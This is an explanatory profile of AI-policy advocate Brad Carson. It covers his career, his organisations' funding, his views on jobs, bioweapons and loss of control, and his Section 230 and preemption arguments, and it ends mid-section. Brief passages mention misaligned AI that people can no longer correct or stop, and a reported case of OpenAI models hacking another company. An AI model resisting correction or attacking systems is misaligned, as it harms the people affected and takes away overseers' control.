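# Brad Carson's views on the risks of AI

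## Who Brad Carson is and how he came to AI policy

Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and a former Pentagon official who campaigns for government regulation of artificial intelligence. He is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safety rules, and co-founded Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour such rules. Since 2025 he has argued on podcasts, in talks and in the press that AI could do enormous good but could also be extremely dangerous, and that Congress should not leave the companies that build it to decide how much care to take. In November 2026 Politico reported that he was likely to run for president, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026).

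### Career

Carson represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005, then ran for the Senate and lost. He worked in weapons intelligence for the Navy in Iraq. Under President Obama he became general counsel of the Army, then its under secretary, then acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness. He was president of the University of Tulsa from 2021 to 2025.

He traces his interest in AI to his time at the Pentagon and the University of Tulsa. In December 2025 he told *The Digital Executive*, a business podcast, that his knowledge of how defence policy gets made and his expertise in AI left him "almost uniquely positioned" to say how the technology would affect it (Coruzant, *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*). He is a lawyer, not an engineer, and his claim to know defence policy is stronger than his claim to expertise in AI. At Tulsa he watched AI begin to change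 how students learn. During his tenure the university brought back degrees in philosophy, religion and music. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, he defends those subjects by arguing that machines will soon displace much of the work people now train for.

He did not leave the university to found ARI. He and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, started it in late 2023, and Carson held both jobs for about a year and a half before going full time in mid-2025. (Roll Call puts the move in May; Carson has said June.)

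In early 2026 Carson described two sets of worries about AI to Roll Call. The first, which he calls near-term harms, is the damage AI already does: danger to children, discrimination by algorithms, and students relying on chatbots to do their work. The second is longer-term and includes misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He thinks the near-term harms make the longer-term risks harder to deal with because they wear down the institutions that would have to respond.

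### The lesson of social media

Carson said on *The Digital Executive* that he launched ARI because he had seen at the Pentagon and in higher education that these technologies would transform the world, and he wanted to help shape them. He also said people had come to doubt that social media was even a net benefit, especially for the young. For that reason, he wants "reasonable guardrails" for AI. He thinks the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general models, should be open about what they are doing. He also wants them to do pre-deployment testing, which means checking before release whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, coach a child into self-harm or help a terrorist make a weapon.

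Three months later, he drew the same lesson from a law when he spoke with the political journalist Chuck Todd in The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* (2026). His example was Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed it, Carson said, when few people were online and Google and Facebook were "just a gleam" in their founders' eyes. The companies then grew rich enough to defend the immunity, and nobody could undo it.

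Carson overstated the problem when he told Todd that families who sue a social media company "have no recourse at all". Section 230 covers content that comes from others, not everything a company makes or does, and courts have let some suits over product design go forward. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. His point about permanence is stronger, because in the law's first thirty years Congress made only one major cut to the immunity, in 2018, for sex trafficking.

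Carson wants government to act on AI early, but he also says the great mistake of 1996 was to legislate before anyone understood the technology. These views are consistent only because the law he objects to, Section 230, granted companies immunity. He wants Congress to pass light rules that it can revise and let courts work out liability case by case, without promising companies in advance that they will never be liable for the damage. For the same reason, he opposes most proposals for preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. He told Todd that the current proposals amount to repeating Section 230.

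### What ARI stands for

ARI is a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that may lobby freely and need not disclose its donors. Its *Ten Principles for AI Policy* argues that nobody can confidently predict whether AI will stagnate or advance rapidly, so policy has to work in either case. Government should therefore build what ARI calls "regulatory muscle", the people, institutions and laws it would need to act later, and begin with existing harms, such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. Rules should vary with the risk a system poses, and where possible government should prefer voluntary tools, such as standards and its own purchasing, to mandates. ARI also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and warns against regulating so heavily that the country falls behind.

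One of the ten is about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Lawmakers rely on AI companies because most of the expertise is there. ARI calls this a key reason it was founded, since it would offer expertise "without financial conflicts of interest". The group has invited people to judge it by that standard.

ARI's specific demands are firmer than its principles. *Our Priorities* calls for mandatory evaluation of advanced models for dangerous capabilities, clear liability for AI agents, protection for whistleblowers at the labs and tighter export controls on advanced chips. It opposes preemption "until and unless" strong federal guardrails exist. By August 2026, ARI was calling for binding federal safety standards for developers, assurance that developers meet them and prompt disclosure of material changes, in *Responsible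 Innovation at the Frontier*. These demands replaced the early preference for voluntary tools, at least for the frontier labs.

### Public First Action

Public First Action tries to influence who gets into office, whereas ARI tries to persuade people already there. Carson founded Public First Action in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and told Todd that it "kind of spun out of" ARI. Like ARI, it is a 501(c)(4), but it has three super PACs attached, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it names its donors and does not coordinate with candidates.

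The founders initially hoped to raise $50 million. By the end of June 2026 they had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that the two groups disagree less than their advertising implies. Both accept some guardrails, and their sharpest dispute is over state laws. By then, Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one, Alex Bores's New York congressional primary. It also spends on persuasion outside elections. In July it announced a $15 million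 project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

Carson has described his test for supporting candidates in different ways. He told Roll Call that he and Stewart would back people who want reasonable guardrails and oppose selling China the best American chips. He told Todd that a candidate need only believe in "having a democratic debate about AI". Almost anyone could pass the second test, so a group that spends millions in primaries presumably applies something closer to the first.

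Carson criticizes the system he works in. He told Todd that super PACs are "really destroying American democracy" and that he would be "happy to stand down if everyone else would as well". That offer commits him to little, since nobody expects everyone else to stand down. In one North Carolina race that his network entered, he said, each candidate spent about $100,000, while super PACs spent a couple of million on each side. His reason for staying in is that popular ideas lose to money. His example was the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on platforms' duties to minors, which he said had passed both chambers before the leadership blocked it. In fact, only the Senate passed it, by 91 to 3 in July 2024, and House leaders never brought it to a vote in that Congress, so the example still supports his point.

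### Who pays, and whether it matters

Carson told Todd that ARI was funded by family foundations and charities, including Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and the Packard Foundation, and took no money from the tech sector "at all". When Todd pointed out that the Packard fortune came from Hewlett-Packard, Carson agreed that some donors "even work for the labs today", mentioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but repeated that ARI takes no corporate contributions.

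The restated rule is the accurate one. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* says the group refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States. It lists as supporters Inclusive Abundance Action, the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, and individuals including Steve Newman and the two founders and their wives. ARI's *Support Us* says more broadly that the group does not "take money from industry", and adds that it runs independently of its donors. The first wording plainly allows a personal cheque from an Anthropic researcher, but such a cheque is hard to reconcile with the second. Much of the foundation money also originated in technology, and Roll Call traced it to founders of eBay and Facebook.

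Before Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, it recommended $3 million for ARI over two years, from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It is the best-known funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. After interviewing Carson, the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* added a note to the episode saying it had learned since recording that philanthropy aligned with effective altruism backs ARI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, blames "propaganda money" for turning Americans against AI, and Fortune (2025) identified the money he meant as coming largely from effective altruists.

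ARI names Coefficient Giving as a funder on its website. The foundation is worried about catastrophic AI and chose to support a group that shares the worry. Such groups therefore have more money than they would otherwise have, which is a reason to check Carson's claims, though it doesn't make any of them false. The grant isn't a conflict of interest of the usual kind, because a foundation does not profit when Congress passes a testing law.

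Anthropic is the harder case, because it is a frontier lab and the rules Carson wants would bind it and its competitors. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced a second $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Carson was therefore speaking loosely when he told Todd that Anthropic contributes to the super PAC network he runs, because the money goes to the nonprofit at the centre of that network. The restriction may have limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the educational work, other donors' money is free for campaigns.

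Those other donors are mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Given the restriction, none of that money could have been Anthropic's, so it came from people whose names voters cannot look up. The newsletter called this ironic for a group that lists transparency as its top AI issue, and noted that Leading the Future, for all its faults, discloses its super PAC donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Six people had given directly to the super PACs, which made their names public, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Carson has told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given.

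Anthropic is the network's largest known donor, but critics sometimes overstate its share. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an online profile of the network, calls the company its chief funder. On the June figures, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the total, and even with the July gift its share would be no more than about 40%. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on political money, counts Anthropic's giving together with that of OpenAI's leaders as one industry's attempt to buy influence. Carson would reject this grouping because he sees his network as the counterweight.

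On the question of independence from Anthropic, Carson says that he and his colleagues set up the group, raised money, "and then we convinced Anthropic to contribute". When Todd suggested that taking Anthropic's money put him on the side of the states, Carson replied that ARI had always been on their side and had led the coalition that twice defeated preemption in Congress. ARI was indeed fighting preemption in 2025, before Anthropic's first gift, so the gift cannot explain its position.

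The money could still affect what he says next. His political network has received $40 million from Anthropic, which gives him a reason to go easy on the company. In the Todd interview he praised Anthropic for its openness and named OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as the forces behind preemption. He may simply believe that, since the companies did take different sides. No public evidence shows a donor dictating a position to ARI or to him. But the broadest claim, that he is "independent of the tech sector entirely", is wrong. It is defensible for ARI if it refers to corporate money, but it does not describe Carson, who runs both organisations.

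### The record of his statements

The two podcast interviews quoted above have full transcripts. The Digital Executive's *Brad Carson on the Future of Frontier AI* (2025) runs eight minutes. The Todd interview runs nearly an hour, and its machine transcript gets names wrong (Anthropic appears once as "Panthropic"). The Roll Call and CNBC articles quote him directly but include only selected quotations.

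Other appearances are known through summaries. The organisers of Carson's May 2025 talk, *14 Ways of Looking at AI* (2025), published an outline of its questions. The hosts' descriptions of The Road to Accountable AI's *Brad Carson* (2025) and All Quiet on the Second Front's *Brad Carson, President of Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2026) summarise the conversations, the second in a single sentence. For a July 2026 interview with *The Politics Guys*, ARI's *In the News* lists topics ranging from mandatory safety testing to autonomous weapons. These summaries are fair evidence of what he talked about but weak evidence of how strongly he put it, which matters when judging how dangerous he thinks AI is.

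## How serious he said the dangers were, 2025 to early 2026

Carson gave his broadest assessment of the danger in December 2025, at the end of an interview with The Digital Executive. According to Coruzant's transcript, he called AI perhaps the most transformative technology "in centuries, if not in human history" and predicted a time of "extraordinary danger". He said some of the paths ahead lead to a world where people are healthier, richer and better educated, while others are "quite dystopian".

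Carson spoke of "extraordinary danger" just after asking what happens to democracy when most people cannot find meaningful work, which suggests he was not warning about human extinction. Earlier in the interview, he included terrorists with biological or chemical weapons in a list of things companies should test for. He did not mention AI escaping human control at any point in the interview.

Carson is also enthusiastic about AI. He told Roll Call that he is a "super user" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for research and coding. He told Todd that ARI does not want to "kill the golden goose". He can find today's models useful and still fear what later ones will do.

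### No probability and no date

Carson does not appear to have publicly given a probability of catastrophe or a date for one. He gave neither in his interviews with The Digital Executive, Roll Call and Todd, nor in his May 2025 talk. The hosts of All Quiet on the Second Front list frontier AI risks among the subjects of their January 2026 conversation with him but report no estimate. Even in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, he wrote in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* that the episode was "not a reason to panic about AI".

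Others do give numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with a former colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 percent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

Carson came closest to giving a date when he told Roll Call that machines will "soon" displace the work people do, leaving them to ask what a good life is "over the next 20 to 50 years". This is too vague to count as a forecast. In his May 2025 talk, he listed the disagreement over when AI will match human abilities among 14 questions he could not settle.

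He did make a prediction about electricity, which affects how fast the technology can advance. He said he had a bet with a friend that the United States would not find enough power for AI unless data centres or chips became much more efficient. He estimated that the country would need about 80 gigawatts of continuous supply within five or six years, equivalent to some 75 reactors like the one at Three Mile Island. If he was right, a shortage of power would delay the most dangerous systems, at least in America. By March 2026 he sounded more hopeful, telling Todd that the AI boom would probably do more than anything else to get the grid repaired.

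Carson's reluctance to name a probability is defensible, because any number would be a guess. But "extraordinary danger" could mean a 1 percent chance of disaster or a 50 percent chance, which would justify different policies. His proposals suggest he thinks the risk warrants regulation but AI is still worth building. He wants light rules and more openness, whereas someone who thought catastrophe likely within a few years would presumably want to stop development.

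### From near-term harms to loss of control

In his most distinctive claim about risk, Carson told Roll Call that near-term harms are linked to loss of control. He counted "AI psychosis" (delusions that long chatbot conversations seem to cause or worsen) among those harms, and said they were all connected to "the degradation of democracy and our ability to think clearly about the future". He said degraded institutions would then be "harder to use" against misaligned AI.

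He had made a narrower version of the argument in May 2025. He said that democracy "frays" because of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and predictive systems, which help decide who gets a loan or which families the authorities investigate for child abuse. This, he said, makes it harder to regulate frontier AI.

Carson's argument starts from the claim that present-day AI damages people's thinking and their politics, but some of the near-term harms he names support this better than others. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay probably learns less. A biased lending model wrongs the applicant, but it does not obviously make a legislature less able to reason. The best-known experiment on recommender systems counts somewhat against Carson's claim. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the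 2020 election and found no significant change in how polarised they were. But three months is short, and the result does not rule out slower damage or damage from chatbots.

His argument also depends on AI being an important cause of institutional decline. Congress worked badly before chatbots existed, and Carson usually blames money for that. AI companies can weaken Congress by lobbying, but they could do that even if their products didn't harm anyone's thinking.

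The final claim, that weak institutions would cope badly with misaligned AI, is the most convincing. A Congress that cannot pass a popular bill on children's safety is unlikely to respond well to a danger that is new, technical and urgent. The claim assumes that protection depends heavily on government. If engineers at the labs learned to make AI reliably correctable, Congress's weakness would matter less, although somebody would still have to make every company use the method.

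Carson told Roll Call that voters' worries about jobs and children would eventually create the momentum for Congress to regulate AI. If so, near-term harms might do more to prepare the country for misaligned AI, by pushing institutions to act, than to weaken it. He hasn't explained why the damage should outweigh the pressure for reform.

Some researchers who study discrimination and surveillance argue that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Carson came close to saying this in May 2025, when he complained that policymakers were fixated on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. He said that every company representative at a conference he had just attended in Spain came from a generative AI firm.

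The evidence on public opinion favours his later position. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. Legislators, however, have limited time to address both. Carson described members of Congress to Roll Call as "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues", and a committee working on deepfakes has less time for loss of control. The two kinds of risk compete least for legislators' time when one law addresses both, as a testing requirement might.

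### Work and the social contract

Carson bases his argument about jobs on the labs' stated goals. He told The Digital Executive that AI "promises to automate all cognitive labor" and that the labs say they want to build a system that can do everything a human can. That is a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In the same interview, Carson treated the labs' goal as an ambition rather than a forecast, saying that if they succeed, AI will affect "the entire social contract".

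He had explained why in May 2025. Since the Enlightenment, he argued, people's relationship with the state has rested largely on their being workers as well as citizens. If machines do the work, he said, the state no longer depends on most people's labour, and he asked what democracy would then mean. He also said "we have no examples" of people without work who thrive. He pointed to his old congressional district, where light manufacturing left for Mexico, Vietnam and China, and opiates and methamphetamine followed. He also cited the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who described something similar in American inner cities.

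That is too strong, because many retired people thrive. They also have pensions, whereas the places Carson described lost their wages and tax base along with their jobs, so we can't tell from them whether idleness or poverty did the harm. The difference matters for policy because money could replace lost wages, but it would not obviously replace the standing that Carson thinks people get from being needed. His history is shaky too, since for much of the period he had in mind, only property owners could vote, which excluded labourers.

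Economists disagree about whether mass displacement will happen, and Carson asked in the talk whether they were simply using different models. Two that he named differ in how much of the economy's income goes to workers. In the Cobb-Douglas model, output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, such as machines, L is labour and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, workers then receive the share 1−α of everything the economy produces, however many machines firms buy. This fits the optimists' point, as Carson reported it, that labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 55 percent through decades of upheaval. In the Leontief model, firms need machines and workers in fixed proportions, so the gains go to whichever is scarcer.

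In both models, though, only people supply labour, and the labs are trying to build machines that supply it too. If they succeed, workers will compete with machines that do the same job for the price of electricity and chips, and wages can fall towards that price. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether some valuable work will remain that only people can do. Carson said in May that he could not resolve it. By early 2026 he told Roll Call flatly that displacement was coming "soon", but did not say what had changed his mind.

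His answer is that the gains must be shared. The Road to Accountable AI interviewed him in November 2025 under the title "Sharing AI's Bounty". According to the host's summary, he argued that AI, unlike electricity or the car, has been unpopular from the start, and that companies must spread its benefits widely if it is to succeed politically and not tear apart the social fabric. The summary mentions no tax, dividend or public stake in the companies as a way to do this. He did not propose one to The Digital Executive either, where his remedies were higher pay for government engineers and a role for insurers in policing the industry. He called for "a better social contract" when speaking to Todd, and his most concrete proposal was that data centres should pay for the electricity and grid improvements they need. That would protect household bills but would not help people who had lost their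 jobs.

### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Carson was fairly sceptical about the danger of biological weapons. In a university course he once taught on terrorism, he used to ask his students why terrorists prefer explosives and guns. His answer was that the alternatives are hard to make and conventional attacks are cheap. He said the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000 to mount and did trillions of dollars of damage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and highly trained recruits, yet its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped. Apart from Aum, he said, "no one really tries to do it". That overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, but the FBI blamed those on an Army biodefence scientist, which supports his point that such weapons are hard to make.

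By October his emphasis had changed. Scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere had shown that AI could redesign known toxins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. "We need to start taking the threat of AI-designed bioweapons seriously," Carson said in an ARI press release by MacKenzie, *Study Exposes Loophole for Creation of AI Bioweapons*. He compared this to painting a hand grenade a different colour and walking it through airport security. The comparison overstates what the study showed, because a painted grenade still explodes, whereas the researchers worked on computers and did not show that the altered toxins would still poison anyone. They had also helped to patch the loophole before they published.

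The two positions are consistent if terrorists have avoided biological weapons because the work is too difficult, since AI might remove that obstacle. If they have avoided them because bombs already give them what they want, better AI would matter less. Carson has not said how much weight he gives each explanation.

### "Better than PhD virologists"

In March 2026 Carson went further, telling Chuck Todd on The Chuck Toddcast, "We already know that most of these models are better than PhD virologists." He added that a model able to make a biological weapon should be illegal to release.

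The claim is most likely based on the Virology Capabilities Test, for which experts wrote questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of them with images. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question offers between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Even with only four statements, a random answer is right about one time in sixteen. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI or a colleague.

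The virologists still averaged only 22.1 percent, against 43.8 percent for the best model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats these figures but warns that models can score too well if their training data included similar questions. The top model beat 94 percent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. So Carson had good grounds for saying that a leading model outperforms virologists on this test. His phrase "most of these models" goes beyond that result, though by March 2026 it was a reasonable guess about the newest systems from the big labs. But he exaggerated when he said "better than PhD virologists" without mentioning a test. Virologists also grow cells, handle samples and notice when something looks wrong, and nobody had shown a chatbot doing those things better.

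Two experiments from early 2026 show how much the distinction matters. Zhang and colleagues gave difficult written and computer-based problems to people with little biology experience. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. However, only ten people took the written tests, and no one did any laboratory work.

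*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The AI models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

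This is the best evidence against treating a test score as the ability to make a weapon, but it does not show that AI is no help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Those with AI got further at 21 of 22 stages, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

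Even a skilled user with a better model would have to obtain the materials, make the biological agent and spread it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone must physically make and test any sequence an AI designs, and that the sequence may not work. DNA suppliers are therefore an obvious place to stop an attacker, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has endorsed a bill that would require them to screen orders.

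Evidence from newer models has nonetheless given Carson's view more support. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons, though it fell short of the company's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. Carson had spoken to Todd of "novel pathogens", but by July 2026 the more immediate danger was that AI would help people make known ones.

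## Testing, liability and the role of Congress, spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Carson used Senate testimony, a long interview and an article to set out what he wanted Congress to do about AI. All three discuss preemption, because Republicans in Washington had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### Four attempts at preemption

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. A later draft would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving a share of $42 billion in federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

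Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), their proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules. House leaders dropped it in December. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, an ARI press release by MacKenzie, Carson said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back".

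President Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told his advisers to recommend legislation that would.

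The White House published its four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", to stop states from regulating AI development, and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over how their own agencies use AI.

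Carson testified two days before the framework came out, and the interview appeared the day before it did, so in both he was responding to the earlier attempts. He responds to the framework itself only in his April article.

### The Section 230 argument

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on 18 March to mark thirty years of Section 230. Carson's written statement, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), starts with the problem Congress was trying to solve in 1996. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a trial court had held that moderating users' posts made an online service liable for them as a publisher. One part of Section 230 fixed this by protecting good-faith moderation, and Carson calls that part "very reasonable". He objects to the clause that grants immunity for users' posts.

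He gives two accounts of what went wrong and does not choose between them. In the first, the clause was a mistake from the start, because courts could have worked out the rules case by case. In the second, the problem was *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court ruling. Someone had posted fake adverts on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, giving Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and he received many abusive calls. Zeran sued AOL for being slow to act after he complained. Under older law, a distributor such as a bookshop could be liable for harmful material it knew it was carrying. The court ruled that Section 230 had abolished this rule for platforms, so AOL was immune even though it knew about the posts.

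Carson argues that on either account, the law then stopped changing. Courts dismissed claims, so they never developed rules about what a careful platform owes its users. Section 230 overrode state legislatures' efforts, and Congress could not agree on a replacement. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. He told the senators that the first such law "often becomes the last major law" because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections.

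Carson argues that Section 230 does not already protect chatbots, because its immunity covers only information "provided by another information content provider", and he relies on the word "another". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the user is that other provider. But if a chatbot writes the libel, the user supplied only a prompt, while the company chose the training data, tuned the model and decided how to deploy it. The statute also defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, which supports his argument, though he did not mention it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

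Carson accepts that a platform may keep its immunity when a user posts text that a chatbot wrote. He did not discuss the harder case of a chatbot that accurately summarises someone else's false web page. Courts could disagree about that case, which supports his request that Congress settle the matter before another ruling like *Zeran*. He urged senators to pass a bill from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin that he said would settle it.

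If AI companies have no such immunity today, preemption could give it to them. Carson said this is what the proposals in Congress "really are", because they would stop states from applying their tort and consumer protection laws to AI. That is an overstatement, because the 2025 moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems. Someone harmed by a chatbot could probably still have sued for negligence. The moratorium would have blocked duties written specifically for AI, such as testing or disclosure. Carson's argument about freezing the law is stronger than his claim about immunity, because states could not have responded to new dangers for ten years and nothing would have required Congress to respond in their place.

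### Agencies, auditors and insurers

Carson does not oppose preemption in every case. He told the committee that if Congress overrides state laws, it must replace them with "a genuine federal framework", and he suggested what that framework could contain.

Congress could have agencies set liability standards for different categories of risk. A system that screens job applicants and one that can help design a virus would face different standards, and agencies could revise them without a new statute. This would address Carson's complaint that Section 230 locked in the assumptions of 1996. It would also give a lot of power to officials whom the industry will lobby, and ARI was founded partly because of worries about regulatory capture.

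He also wants a market in independent audits. The government would prefer to buy from companies that pass, and companies that submit to outside review would get a safe harbour, meaning limited legal immunity. The quality of the audits therefore matters a great deal. Companies that pay their own auditors can shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Carson's testimony does not cover who would choose the auditors or how much legal protection companies would get for passing.

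His last suggestion is compulsory liability insurance, with premiums based on what a system can do and how risky it is. Suppose an insurer thinks a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The annual premium would have to be at least $10 million, and halving the risk would save the lab about $5 million a year. Victims would also have an insurer able to pay them.

Insurance works less well for the disasters that worry Carson most. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe affects the premium no more than a $1 billion one, so the lab has little financial reason to prevent the larger one. In nuclear power, compulsory insurance also came with the kind of limit on liability that Carson objects to. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but caps what they can owe after an accident.

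### What labs should report, and when to bar a release

Liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and Carson said more about prevention on The Chuck Toddcast. He said the biggest labs should report to the government on whether their models can create new pathogens or help with cyberattacks. He wanted the reports to go to the Commerce Department, which handles export controls, or the Energy Department, which oversees nuclear weapons. Commerce was a natural choice because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models under voluntary agreements.

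The tests Carson wants for child sexual abuse material would probably require a change in the law, because making such images is a crime even for testers.

Carson told Todd that companies "don't even have to test" for the ability to make a biological weapon. No federal law required such testing, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the European Union requires companies to evaluate the most capable models sold there. Later in the interview, Carson called the California law a good step but "not enough".

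Carson said a model that "could be proven to develop novel pathogens" should not be released, but this rule would be hard to apply. He had just said that most models outperform virologists, so a loose standard of proof might ban products already on sale. A strict standard might require someone to make the pathogen. He also said labs should have safeguards, but did not say whether good ones would make a dangerous model acceptable. Labs already release models that have dangerous knowledge and use filters to block access to it. A law that allowed this might change little, but one that required models to be judged without their filters could stop the release of most new models.

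### A New York notice in Oklahoma

Carson would let the states experiment while Congress waits. He told Todd that states are "more agile, less captured by big money interests". He liked Florida governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, and he wanted employers to tell job applicants when AI is evaluating them.

His best example came from his own newspaper subscription. When he went to renew The Washington Post online, a note under the price said that an algorithm had set it. New York requires businesses that use customers' personal data to set prices to say so. Carson lives in Oklahoma, which he said had no part in it: he saw the note only because the Post has many readers in New York and evidently showed it to everyone. (He added that the Post knew his credit history, but the note as he described it doesn't establish that.)

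The story shows how a state can protect people far outside its borders when a company finds it easier to treat all its customers alike. Opponents of state regulation see this as a problem, because no one in Oklahoma voted for New York's law. Few people will mind a line of text under a price, which costs almost nothing to add, but a state that required expensive tests before release could impose them on the whole country in the same way.

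### Why Congress stalls

Carson thinks most members of Congress would support rules for technology companies if their leaders let them vote. He told Todd that bills get stuck after "a couple of phone calls" from companies that can give millions to the leaders' super PACs. His example was the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate had passed it (Miller, 2024, *Child Online Safety Law Clears the US Senate*), but Carson believed the House had not.

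When Carson spoke, the House had acted only in committee. Two weeks earlier, the committee had voted 28 to 24 for a package containing its own version, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). That version left out the "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from features such as endless scroll. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that the full House passed the package in June by 267 to 117, still without the duty of care, and sent it to the Senate.

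The missing provision is the one supporters consider essential, so the outcome fits Carson's theory reasonably well. But he gave Todd no evidence of the phone calls, and money was not the only obstacle. Civil liberties groups opposed the Senate bill because they feared platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits, and House Speaker Mike Johnson also raised free speech concerns.

The fight over preemption is harder for Carson to explain. Rich companies and the president wanted preemption, but it lost 99 to 1. It may be easier to use money to stop a bill than to pass one, because a bill can fail at many points. That would explain why the industry could not get preemption through Congress and why Carson cannot get a testing law through.

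### The airline comparison and the case for one national rule

Carson responded to the White House framework on 3 April in a Tech Policy Press article, *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026). The promise in the title refers to the December order, which said a national framework should protect children, respect copyrights and safeguard communities.

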